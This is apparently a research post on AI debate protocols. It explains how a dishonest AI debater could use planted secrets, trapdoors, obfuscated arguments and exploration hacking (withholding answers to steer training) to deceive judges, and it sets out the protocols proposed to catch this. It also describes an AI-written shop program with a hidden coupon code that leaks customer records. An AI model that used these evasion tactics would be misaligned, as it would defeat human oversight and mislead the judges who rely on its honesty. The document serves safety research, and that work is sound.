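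To test that debater, the opponent needs a supply of random-looking *x* values for which it already knows solutions. It can choose any *x* and *w*, but the hash will look random, and getting all zeros would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The opponent therefore can't feasibly produce even one solved example.

The obstacle disappears if the puzzle is changed slightly, so that the question gives two random strings, *x* and *y*, and asks for a *w* such that *h*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. To make up a question, the opponent picks *x* and *w* at random, computes *y*, and publishes *x* and *y*. These strings are connected through *w*, unlike the unrelated strings in a real question, but nobody without *w* can feasibly detect the connection.

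*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* offers the explanation that the opponent needs freedom to choose the output. It has this freedom with planted cliques, because it can decide which lines to add to the network, and with *k*-SAT, a type of puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions with *k* parts each. With *k* = 3, a condition might read "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The opponent first chooses secret values for all the variables. For each condition, it then draws three variables at random and decides whether each part asks for "true" or "false". The secret values satisfy seven of the eight possible combinations.

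This recipe shows how easily a made-up problem can be detected. If the opponent picks evenly among the seven ways, each part requires the variable's secret value in four of them, or 57% of the time. If a variable appears 1,000 times, about 571 of its appearances would require its secret value, against about 500 in an ordinary random puzzle. A copy that counted how many appearances require each value could recognize the test and probably solve it too. Subtler recipes remove this clue, but the opponent has to be sure they leave no others.

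The same idea applies to any problem of the form "given *x* and *y*, find *w* such that *M*(*x*, *w*) = *y*", where *M* is a fast checking program. The opponent picks *x* and *w*, runs *M* and publishes the output. The post leaves open how to pick *x* and *w* so that the result resembles the questions that come up in practice. This is easy for random strings. For a code review, the opponent could insert a bug into a program, but both the program and the bug would have to resemble the ones that decide real reviews.

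### A fix that asks too much

One way to guarantee a resemblance is to restrict which questions people debate, so that every question comes up about as often as its opposite. The opposite question asks for a *w* that the checking program rejects instead of one it accepts. Formally, the probability of (*x*, *M*) must be smaller than a polynomial times the probability of (*x*, not-*M*).

The opponent could then pick *x* and *w* by any method and run the program. If the program accepts *w*, the opponent has a solved example of the question. If it rejects *w*, the opponent has a solved example of the opposite question. Because both kinds of question are common in real debates, the opponent can discard some examples until the rest match the real mixture.

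The post rejects this restriction because of a pair of questions about routes. The first is whether a road map has a route between two given towns that uses at most *k* roads and visits no town twice. The second is the same except that the route must use more than *k* roads. Suppose *k* is 3 and the opponent draws a route at random. A route with two roads solves the first question, and a route with five solves the second.

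A computer can quickly find the shortest route even on a map with millions of towns, so two AI debaters could reasonably argue about it. The opposite question amounts to finding the longest route, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including factoring. Requiring both questions to come up about equally often would therefore force debaters to answer questions that neither can feasibly solve.

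The post leaves open which problems the test works for. It calls for a more natural counterexample than the hash puzzle, one where an ordinary problem breaks into hard sub-questions that nobody can plant. It also suggests that protocols might use the fact that real questions come from some natural source, such as a model's training data.

### "I don't know"

In the comments under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a critic asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". Even with no memory of the debate, the copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of the number it was given. If it said so, the opponent would have no lie to expose and would again have to guess which sub-question in the real argument is wrong.

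The reply was that repeated answers of "I don't know" could be evidence that a debater can't solve the real problem. If copies of the debater can't answer any of the made-up problems, it probably can't answer the real one either. But this requires an argument that the two kinds of problem are about equally hard. According to the reply itself, nobody knew how to state that assumption in a useful form, so there is no proof that the proposal works.

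The assumption is unreliable because problems that look alike can differ greatly in how hard they are for a given method. The numbers 8051 and 8129 are almost the same size, and each is the product of two primes. The difference-of-squares trick factors 8051 at the first attempt, but it takes 285 attempts to factor 8129, which is 11 times 739. If a copy relied on this trick and gave up on 8129, the judge could not infer from that whether the debater could factor 8051. A debater may also have spent far longer on the real problem than its copy spends on a test.

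A test that uses problems only their maker can solve has to let the other debater admit ignorance without losing. If "I don't know" counted as a loss, the opponent, who chooses the problem, could beat any debater, honest or not, by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

A debater can claim ignorance when it knows the answer. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a related problem as unsolved. A debater might withhold its best answer so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The open problem is to find a protocol that provably prevents this, and the agenda suggests letting debaters extend solutions that are correct but incomplete. Until such a protocol exists, a judge can't safely assume that a debater is telling the truth when it says "I don't know."

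The reply to the critic also promised a different protocol with better properties. This was probably the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented a year later in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. It has no planted problems, and the opponent gives probabilities instead.

### When the liar made the original problem

The critic also pointed to the case of a planted secret by contrasting the copy with a debater that knows the factors of the original number. Suppose the dishonest debater multiplied two 1024-bit primes and now denies that the product has a factor in an interval around one of them. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy about their product, and the copy truthfully says "I don't know".

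The judge can't conclude that the original debater is bluffing, because that debater does know the factors of its own number. The result also wouldn't distinguish it from an honest debater that made a number and told the truth about it, since a copy of the honest debater would say "I don't know" too. The test is meant to detect debaters that claim knowledge they lack, but this one has the knowledge and lies about it.

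The opponent has little trouble making up problems in this case. If the liar had a feasible method for building a number around a secret, an equally capable opponent that knows the method can use it too. The test fails on the proof-of-work puzzle, but there the liar can't find a solution for a random *x* any more than its opponent can. An opponent might still be unable to copy the method if the liar kept it hidden or spent far more computation on it.

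The test can still help the judge question the liar. Once the judge has seen that copies of the debater can't answer such questions, it can ask how the debater knows the answer to this one. If the liar says it made the number, the judge can demand the factors, which refute its claim. If the liar says it was only estimating, the judge can treat the claim as a guess.

This pressure doesn't work on a debater that says a string has no seed, because it can reply that it got the string by flipping coins. In the earlier example of 1,000 strings, 10 of them planted, all the debaters could give this reply. Careful copies of every kind of debater would also behave alike, saying "I don't know" when given a string that the opponent had made from a seed.

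A liar can do better still if its copies can recreate the secret. Suppose the model learned in training to derive its primes from a private phrase by a fixed procedure. A fresh copy that sees a number can rerun the procedure and check whether the resulting prime divides the number. If it does, the number is the liar's own, and the copy repeats the lie. If it doesn't, the copy answers "I don't know". Only the liar's copies can tell its numbers from the opponent's, so the opponent never catches the lie.

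Testing the original debater instead of a copy doesn't help if the debater holds a trapdoor. In the small RSA example with *n* = 55, the opponent picks 8, publishes 17 and asks whether the input was even. The debater uses its secret exponent to recover the 8 and correctly says yes. It can pass any number of these tests and then lie about the one input that decides the debate.

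## Scoring uncertainty and rejecting fragile arguments

A planted test exposes a debater that claims knowledge it lacks, but it doesn't catch a liar that built the problem, because that liar really has the knowledge. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in 2025, lets the honest debater be uncertain. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the prover bets on where those probabilities are wrong. If the estimator spreads its doubt correctly across the sub-claims, it can break even without finding the false one.

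A protocol from October 2026 drops the probabilities. The opponent draws a sub-claim at random, and a claimant loses outright if its argument depends too heavily on single sub-claims. The guarantee holds regardless of what the liar knows, but the protocol also rejects many true claims.

### How the bets work

A prover-estimator debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
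2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into sub-claims, which an agreed rule combines into an answer.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false. The rule turns the marks into an answer, which settles the bet.
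5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for it.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true, which settles the last bet.

"True" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. If the prover bets "too high", it scores the probability minus the judge's answer. If it bets "too low", it scores the judge's answer minus the probability, and "about right" scores 0. For example, if the estimator gives a sub-claim a probability of 0.75 and the judge finds it false, the prover gains 0.75 by betting "too high" and loses 0.75 by betting "too low". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

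The theorem published in 2025 contained a mistake, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The first version required errors to shrink from the sub-claims up to the conclusion. The corrected proof lets them grow by a factor ρ in each layer and raises the stakes of the bets by the same factor each round.

### Stability and the honest prover

The factor ρ measures how fragile an argument is. Suppose the estimator's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the correct probability. The argument is **ρ-stable** if the resulting probability for the conclusion is always within ρε of the correct one.

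For example, suppose people accept a statistical method if more than half of 90 published papers support it, and 60 do. Overturning the conclusion would require at least 15 of those 60 papers to fail, because 45 is not more than half of 90. An estimator that denies the conclusion must therefore be wrong about the 60 papers by an average of at least 15/60 = 0.25. Errors of 0.25 in the sub-claims can change the conclusion's probability by 1, so ρ = 4.

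If a single false sub-claim out of *q* would overturn a conclusion, then ρ = *q*. With 1,000 such sub-claims, an estimator could deny a true conclusion while being wrong by only 0.001 about each, which would leave the prover almost no error to bet against.

The rising stakes make such denials unprofitable when ρ is small. In the example of the papers, with one layer of sub-claims, the starting reward is worth 1/16, the bet on the conclusion has a stake of 1/4, and the bet on a single paper has a stake of 1. If the estimator honestly gives the conclusion a probability of 1, the honest prover collects 1/16 and finds no error to bet on. If the estimator gives it 0, the prover loses the starting reward and bets "too low". The estimator then has two main options:

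- It can give the papers their correct probabilities. The random draw then shows a majority in favor, and the prover's bet on the conclusion pays 1/4.
- It can lower the 60 supporting papers to 0.75 each and arrange its probabilities so that the draw always rejects exactly 15. This agrees with its denial, so the first bet pays nothing. The prover then picks a paper, says that 0.75 is too low, and earns 1/4 when the judge finds that the paper supports the method.

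The honest prover earns 1/4 in both cases, four times what an honest estimator would have given it, and the estimator does best by telling the truth.

With *d* layers of sub-claims, the corrected theorem guarantees an honest prover an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however much computing power the estimator has. This half of the result, called **completeness**, requires a stable argument and a prover that can answer every sub-claim in it. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of the questions, the guarantee covers all but a fraction 2γ of them.

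### A prover that planted the factor

Now suppose the prover falsely says that 8051 is prime. It argues that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 22, from 23 to 44, from 45 to 66, or from 67 to 89. These four ranges are enough because a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. If 8051 were too large to factor, a fast primality test would still show that it is composite, so the estimator would give the conclusion a probability of 0. One of the ranges must contain a factor, but the estimator couldn't tell which, so it would give each "no factor" statement a probability of 3/4.

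These four probabilities can't be independent. If they were, a random draw would mark all four statements true about 32% of the time, which contradicts the 0 and lets the prover win its first bet. The estimator instead makes each probability depend on the earlier draws. The first statement gets 3/4. As long as every earlier statement was marked true, the second gets 2/3, the third 1/2 and the fourth 0. Once one statement is marked false, the rest get 1. Each statement still has a 3/4 chance overall, and every draw marks exactly one false.

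The prover now picks a range and makes the last bet, which pays as follows:

| Bet on "no factor in this range" | The range has no factor | The range has a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 is too high | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 3/4 is too low | +0.25 | −0.75 |

A prover that doesn't know the factors has a one in four chance of picking the range that contains the factor. If it says "too high", it earns 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0 on average, and "too low" also averages 0. The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments in this way. When neither side can find the flaw, the estimator's probability reflects that uncertainty, so the prover gains nothing on average.

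A prover that made 8051 by multiplying 83 and 97 picks the range from 67 to 89, says that the estimate of 3/4 is too high, and reveals 83. It gets a reward of 0.75 every time. Revealing 83 shows the judge that 8051 is composite and that the prover's own answer was wrong, but the protocol rewards provers for finding the estimator's errors. An argument that needs all four statements has ρ = 4, so an honest prover in a debate of this size gets 1/16. The prover with the planted factor gets 12 times as much, so training on these rewards would teach it to plant more factors.

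### An estimator that consults the prover

The proof closes this gap by fixing the prover's strategy first and then building the estimator. The estimator is a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations, any of which may run the prover's strategy and use the result. Before it announces anything, the estimator can run the strategy on four probabilities of 3/4 to find out which bet it would make.

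The strategy would bet that the fourth probability is too high. The estimator cuts that probability to 1/2 and raises the other three to 5/6, so that the four statements' chances of being false still add up to 1, matching the one factor. The strategy would still bet that the fourth is too high, so the estimator keeps cutting until the fourth statement has a probability of 0 and the others have 1, which leaves no error to exploit when the real bet is made.

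If the prover bets on ranges at random, it keeps its secret but earns only what a guesser would. To profit from the secret, it has to make bets that depend on it, and an estimator that sees those bets in advance learns from them. This works only if a fresh call to the prover's strategy uses the same secret, which it may not if the prover drew the secret from private randomness.

The full proof handles any strategy, including ones that mix bluffs with informed bets. It starts with equal probabilities for all 2^*q* combinations of answers to the *q* sub-claims. It then looks for a test, built from a few calls to the prover's strategy, that can tell the estimator's probabilities from the correct answers with an average advantage of at least δ. If there is such a test, it shifts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. The proof shows that this can happen only about 2^*q*/δ² times,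 after which no remaining bet gains the prover much.

The resulting bound, called **soundness**, is that a prover earns on average less than

P(its answer is correct) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computation. A prover that is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn at most 60% of the honest reward, plus η. Stability isn't a condition here, so a liar gains nothing by making a fragile argument. If both debaters play close to their best responses, and honest provers have stable arguments that they can answer for, the theorem says that the prover's answers are right with a probability above 1 − 5ε. For ε = 1%, this is more than 95%.

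The estimator needs a circuit with a size on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η², where *q* is the number of sub-claims per layer and *n* is the length of the question. The exponential factor is 4,096 with four sub-claims per layer, but 2²⁷⁰ with the 90 papers, which exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real estimator might need a far smaller circuit, but the theorem's guarantee is useful only when each layer has a handful of sub-claims. The margin η must also be small compared with the honest reward, which is 1/4096 with ρ = 4 and five layers.

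The larger problem is that nobody could carry out the construction, because choosing each shift requires knowing how the correct answers differ on average from the estimator's probabilities, and finding this out can take exponential time. The theorem shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists, so training would have to find one. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case sketch with Buhl, asked in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post whether the mere existence of such estimators might be too weak to matter in practice.

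The result also holds only on average over the questions and only for an estimator that adapts to the prover. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. A developer would imitate this in training by updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. If the estimator lags behind, the prover benefits from planting secrets until it catches up. The developer might notice this from the payoffs, because a prover whose payoff is much higher than 1/ρ^(*d*+1) must be facing an estimator that makes mistakes. However, an honest prover would also get a higher payoff than usual against a poor estimator.

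### A first attempt to train the two debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both the prover and the estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long, and larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims. Most of the work used a one-billion-parameter model, with extra runs at three and eight billion. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

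Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the quality of its probabilities varied widely without steadily improving. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and it behaved much like the model it started as. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claims they should have supported, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 50%.

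Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training changes a model, rather than to scale. Their evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations. The eight-billion-parameter run lasted 120 iterations and took four days, and they list small models and shallow debates among the limitations. They don't think the results refute the theory. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but not what happens when a capable prover has a planted secret.

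### Drawing sub-claims at random

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* needs neither probabilities nor access to the liar's strategy. One debater, the claimant, defends an answer against an opponent over a fixed number of layers *d*. In each layer:

1. The claimant breaks its current claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the current claim, the claimant loses.
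2. The opponent computes the argument's ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, the claimant loses.
3. The opponent draws one sub-claim at random, using weights from the same computation, and the debate continues on it.

After the last layer, the judge decides the remaining sub-claim. The claimant wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

The opponent gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Of all such weightings, it chooses the one with the smallest total weight. That total is called the **fractional block sensitivity** of the argument, and it equals the ρ in the corrected stability condition. The probability of drawing a sub-claim is its weight divided by ρ.

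In the papers example, overturning the conclusion requires reversing at least 15 of the 60 supporting papers, so a weight of 1/15 per paper is enough, and the total is 60/15 = 4. If all *q* sub-claims must be true, reversing any one of them overturns the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is *q*.

Unequal weights help when some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose the conclusion requires a majority of the papers and also requires that a new data set is genuine. The data set gets a weight of 1 and the 60 papers get 1/15 each, for a total of 5. The opponent then draws a false sub-claim one time in five if the conclusion is false, whether because somebody faked the data or because 15 of the papers fail.

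After *d* layers, a claimant with a false conclusion has lost with a probability of at least ρ^(−*d*). Correcting all of its false answers would change the conclusion, so those answers form a set that can overturn it. Their total weight is therefore at least 1, while all the answers together weigh at most ρ, so the opponent draws a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The next layer then also starts from a false claim, and the same reasoning applies at each layer.

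Knowing which sub-claim is false doesn't help the liar, because it has to commit to its answers before the opponent picks a sub-claim at random. The opponent only needs to understand how the sub-claims fit together and have a source of random numbers that the liar can't predict. In ordinary recursive debate, a liar with a planted secret could benefit from steering the debate, but here it can't steer because it never chooses where the debate goes.

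However, ρ^(−*d*) can be small. With ρ = 4 and three layers it is 1/64, so the debaters need 293 runs to catch a false claim with 99% probability. That is still far fewer than the 729,000 final sub-claims in a tree that splits into 90 parts at each of three layers. If the judge made no mistakes, an honest claimant would win every run, so a single loss would prove that the claimant lied. But judges do make mistakes, and one who is wrong 1% of the time would make an honest claimant lose at least once in 293 runs about 95% of the time. The developer would instead have to compare loss rates, which would be roughly 1% for an honest claimant and at least about 2.5% for a liar. Telling these apart with 99% reliability takes about 1,500 runs and requires the judge's errors to be independent.

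### What random draws do to planted secrets

The method works well against the auditor that kept a lucky sample of expense claims. Suppose the auditor asserts that all 100,000 claims are in order and concludes that at most 1% are fraudulent. More than 1,000 claims would have to be fraudulent to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is about 100. The opponent draws the sample after the auditor has committed to its answers, so the hundreds of seeds the auditor tried in private do not help it. If 3% of the claims are fraudulent, 152 draws will find at least one fraudulent claim with 99% probability.

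The denial "8051 has no factor in any of these four ranges" has ρ = 4. The opponent draws the range with 83 in it one time in four, so seventeen runs would catch the lie 99% of the time. A similar denial about a 2048-bit product of two 1024-bit primes needs roughly 2⁵¹² ranges, because the smaller prime could be almost any 1024-bit number and a judge can use Coppersmith's method to settle a range only if it holds no more than about 2⁵¹² numbers.

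A dishonest claimant can list the whole search space in one layer, but then ρ is about 2⁵¹² and the claimant loses at the second step. It can instead keep halving the search space. Each halving has ρ = 2, which would pass any sensible limit, but the claimant needs about 512 layers, so each run catches the lie with a probability of about 2^(−512). The protocol must therefore limit the number of layers as well as ρ. With ρ at most 4 and ten layers, the claimant can get no further than about a million ranges of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁴ numbers each, and no judge can settle a range that large.

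The debate then ends with a claim that looks almost certainly true, such as "there is no factor among these 2¹⁰⁰⁴ numbers". The theorem assumes that the judge decides this claim correctly. About once in a million runs, the random draws lead to the range that contains the factor, and the claim is false. A judge who goes by the odds would accept it in that run too, so the liar would never lose. The judge therefore has to reject a final claim that it can't check. The same applies to the claim that a 256-bit string has no 128-bit seed, because a single match among the 2¹²⁸ possible seeds would refute it.

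A liar could try to replace such a fragile argument with one that only looks stable. Suppose it runs 90 statistical tests for randomness on its planted string, the string passes them all, and the liar argues that the string has no seed because it passes a majority of the tests. Reversing the conclusion would take 45 failed tests, so ρ = 2, and every sub-claim that the opponent could draw is true. But the conclusion is false, because the liar generated the string from a seed, using a good pseudorandom generator whose output passes these tests.

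The theorem rules this out by requiring a valid combining rule, one that always gives the correct conclusion when the answers to the sub-claims are correct. People have to check the rule's validity, so a liar with a planted string would try to convince them that an invalid rule is valid. A judge who believes that passing 90 tests is strong evidence against a seed would accept the rule, and the liar would win before the first draw.

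Changing the question to a stable one can also fail to rule out a trapdoor. The AI that wrote the shop program can't give a stable argument that no coupon code sends the customer records to a stranger, because one code out of about 4.8 × 10²⁸ would refute it. It can easily show that at least 99% of the codes are harmless, and that claim is stable and true, but the AI still has the code that sends the records.

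### Why cleverer questions wouldn't help

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that debaters can ask a person questions but can't examine how the person reaches the answers. Suppose that an argument has *d* layers, every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Reaching the right verdict with probability at least 1 − *e*, where *e* is less than 1/2, then requires asking at least (1 − 2*e*)ρ^*d* of those questions. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and three layers, this is 63 questions.

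The bound applies even to a checker that sees the whole argument and has an honest opponent helping it. However the checker spreads its questions, some set of bottom sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion gets at most a ρ^(−*d*) share of the questions. If the false answers are in that set, the checker will probably never ask about them, and everything else it sees will look the same as in an honest argument.

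The bound applies to methods that question a judge, so mathematical methods that don't use the judge may avoid it. A debater that has the prime factors of *N*, for instance, can still publish them instead of listing ranges.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, examine two other ways to check a long argument with little work and without an opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them honest. In their version, a single prover writes down every question it would ask people, along with the answers, and a verifier checks a few entries at random.

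Checking a sample of the prover's answers is enough only if the conclusion still holds when a small fraction of them are wrong. The number of checks the verifier needs grows roughly as one over that fraction. The prover also has to show that it asked the right questions, since a question may depend on earlier answers. When questions do depend on earlier answers, the prover first commits to its list of questions and answers by sending a short checksum, so it can't change the list after seeing what the verifier wants to check. Some of these protocols are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so a planted secret wouldn't help the prover cheat in them.

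*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treats this requirement as the special case of stability in which every sub-claim has the same weight. Equal weights do worse when one sub-claim matters more than the others. With the 90 papers and the data set, a verifier that sampled all 91 equally would find the faked data one time in 91 instead of one time in five. The prover must also run the full computation, so, like a debater, it can't prove that a string has no seed.

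The second way gets past the black-box limit by assuming that the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a wrong line matches the right one at no more than one point. Similarly, a lie about one value of a low-degree polynomial makes nearly all the other claimed values wrong, so a single random check is likely to expose it. In this case, Chen and colleagues need to query the source of the answers only once. The method suits databases because any table of bits can be extended to such a polynomial in a standard way.

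Extending a problem to a polynomial, so that a verifier can predict one answer from others, probably doesn't work for human judgement. Nobody has a formula for human judgement that would allow such predictions, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that anyone could adapt such methods. Irving made the related point, in the comments on the 2025 protocol, that if a prover didn't have to know the answers to its own sub-claims, it could extend any problem in this way and would always seem to have plenty of independent evidence. For a planted string, the claims about the extended problem would be as hard to answer as the original one.

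### True arguments that lose

Rejecting fragile arguments means rejecting many correct ones. One false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so its ρ is the number of steps. The protocol could still handle a proof of 1,000 steps by setting a high limit on ρ, but catching one false step with 99% probability would take about 4,600 draws, which is more work than reading the proof.

This drawback is arguably acceptable when the steps depend on people's opinions. If a conclusion needs 50 supporting papers out of 99 and has exactly 50, one misjudged paper reverses it, and people sometimes misjudge papers. Scientists already apply the same standard when they drop one study at a time from a literature review to see whether the result changes. The drawback is much harder to justify for claims that are precise by nature, such as whether a program ever leaks data. One suggestion from the work on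 prover-estimator debate is to require computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical sub-claims and use probabilities for the rest. This would allow the 1,000-step proof, but not a true claim that a random string has no seed, because that claim is precise but has no known short proof.

Arguments can become more stable if several independent pieces of evidence support each sub-claim. This follows John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. For example, several people could answer each question, with the majority deciding. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that somebody has to know that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they doubt that a human judge could always tell. The 90 randomness tests, for instance, are not independent evidence, since one planted seed explains why the string passes all of them.

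Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in comments under the 2025 post but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her original post. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and didn't think the protocol should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. In her view, people could always stop dishonest arguments by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was telling them apart from honest arguments that are just as long and fragile.

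In Barnes's RSA-2048 example, the honest debater's proof and the dishonest debater's two denials both fail if a single step is wrong. Barnes noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can add up like this, so it treats the two debaters alike. But the honest debater knows more, because it understands the mathematics well enough to tell quickly whether a lemma is wrong, while neither debater could say which range contains the factor. She would like a protocol that accepts long, fragile arguments when the debaters have this kind of understanding and rejects them when they don't.

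The July 2026 correction loosened the condition she criticized by letting errors grow from layer to layer. But an argument that needs every step has the largest possible ρ, and by the lower bound, checking it through a black-box judge takes about as much work as asking about every step. Her objection therefore also applies to the October protocol.

Irving agreed with her that the open question is empirical. Debaters may be able to find stable arguments for most of what they know, and Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had failed to look for independent lines of evidence. To measure this, Pfau suggested having two debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would need evidence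 about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

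## Rules on disclosure and on where objects come from

Random draws and stability rules test an argument, but they can't show whether a 256-bit string came from coin flips or from a seed. No feasible test of the string can show this either, so a judge has to consider how the string was made. The judge can choose such objects itself, require the debater to publish how it generated them, or count unexplained objects against the debater who introduced them.

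### Letting the judge choose

Suppose an argument needs a random-looking string, and the judge draws one by flipping 256 coins. The chance that the string has a 128-bit seed is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If a debater then claims that it has no seed, the judge can safely accept the claim because it is almost certainly true.

If the debater doesn't trust the judge to choose a string at random, the debater and the judge can each supply a string and add the two together. In the toy generator that raises a two-digit seed to the fifth power, the dishonest debater publishes 3957, which has the seed 37. The judge then draws 6201. Adding digit by digit and dropping the carries gives 9158, which has no seed. Whatever the debater publishes, at most 100 of the judge's 10,000 possible draws give a sum that has a seed.

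The order matters because a debater who saw 6201 first could publish 7756, which makes the sum 3957 again. If neither side wants to go first, each can publish a hash of its string, with some extra random bits so that nobody can guess it, and reveal the string afterward. A debater who dislikes the sum might refuse to reveal, so a refusal has to count as a loss.

With factoring, by contrast, a judge who multiplies two secret primes knows the factors and can check any claim about them. If the judge instead picks a number that nobody has factored, such as RSA-2048, the dishonest debater has no secret but can still use the obfuscated argument about two ranges of factors.

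Several parties can also make a number together so that none of them learns its factors. They generate candidates until one is the product of two primes, so a cheating party can spoil candidates it dislikes and pass the failures off as chance. *Multiparty Generation of an RSA Modulus* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol with a check that exposes this cheating afterward.

The judge can choose an object only when the argument would work just as well with any other object of the same kind. For example, a factory's scheduling requirements have to describe that factory, so the judge cannot draw them at random.

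### Publishing the steps

A debater that needs a random-looking string can hash a short phrase, such as "debate 12, string 1", and publish the phrase so that anyone can repeat the calculation. To plant a seed, the debater would need a phrase whose hash is one of the generator's outputs, and only about one phrase in 2¹²⁸ has such a hash.

A debater that made a number by multiplying two primes can't publish its steps without publishing the primes, which refute its lie. It could instead claim that the number came from a hash, so the judge has to require a recipe that produces every digit. Suppose the hash gives only the first two digits of a four-digit number, 80. The debater can pick the prime 83, divide 8000 and 8099 by it, and look for a prime between 96.4 and 97.6. It finds 97, and the product is 8051. The same method lets a debater choose roughly the first thousand bits of a 2048-bit number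 and still know both factors.

Cryptographers have long had a version of this rule for the large primes that many users share. Some encryption and signature systems are secure only if it is hard to recover an exponent *x* from the remainder when *g*^*x* is divided by a prime *p*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for one such system describes how to make *p* from a random seed with a hash function. It suggests publishing the seed but does not require it.

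Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, showed what someone could do with a prime that has no published seed. They followed a method that Daniel Gordon described in 1992, which starts from the secret and derives the prime from it. In miniature, the secret could be the polynomial 2*x*² + 3*x* + 2 and the numbers 11 and 7:

2·11² + 3·11·7 + 2·7² = 242 + 231 + 98 = 571.

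The result, 571, is prime, and you can't tell from it which numbers were used to make it. The real version used a polynomial of degree six and two 51-digit numbers to make a 309-digit prime. Anyone who knows the polynomial can recover exponents with a much faster form of the number field sieve. Fried and colleagues chose the polynomial from more than 2⁸⁰ possibilities, so searching for it should take at least as long as an ordinary attack.

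Making the prime took 12 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). The main computation that exploited it took about 400 core-years, or two months on academic machines. After that, the team could recover any single exponent in 80 minutes. They cite estimates that an attack on an ordinary prime of this size would need special hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

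A debater that supplied such a prime could recover exponents its opponent chose, so it would pass planted tests as easily as the holder of an RSA trapdoor. Generating the prime by hashing a published seed would prevent this, because fewer than one in 2⁵⁰⁰ primes of this size has such a hidden form, so the hash would practically never produce one.

Fried and colleagues showed that the trapdoor works, but didn't claim that anyone had used it. They searched about 2.1 million primes in public use for badly hidden structure and found it only in a few whose special form was already obvious. The search would have missed a well-hidden trapdoor.

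Fried and colleagues pointed to a set of primes in the internet specification RFC 5114, which came from NIST test data without seeds. More than 900,000 web servers were choosing these primes in September 2016. Whoever generated the test data could have kept a secret trapdoor, but there is no evidence that anyone did. Most experts on a 1992 conference panel thought such a trapdoor would be hard to hide, a view that Fried and colleagues now call mistaken. A judge should therefore be wary of accepting an unexplained prime just because experts think they would notice a trapdoor.

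### Choosing among many recipes

A debater can follow a public recipe exactly and still cheat by trying many recipes and keeping the one that suits it. Cryptographers try to prevent this with "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, which are constants taken from something the designer could not have arranged. One widely used family of primes comes from the binary digits of π, and a 2016 draft of the web security standard TLS 1.3 used primes derived from *e*.

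The digits of π are fixed, but a designer can choose π over *e* or the square root of 2. With 20 famous constants, 10 hash functions, 5 ways of writing the digits and 100 starting positions, a designer has 100,000 innocent-looking ways to generate a value. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, studied this problem for elliptic curves, which many encryption systems use. They assumed that an attacker knows about a weakness in some curves and the public doesn't. How hard it is to get a weak curve into a standard then depends on which justifications the public accepts.

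The table shows how much a choice of 100,000 recipes would help a dishonest debater.

| What the debater wants | Chance with one recipe | Expected successes in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of 200 expense claims that misses all the fraud | 1 in 440 | About 227 |
| An object with a secret weakness that affects one in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| A 256-bit string with a 128-bit seed | At most 1 in 2¹²⁸ | Practically none |
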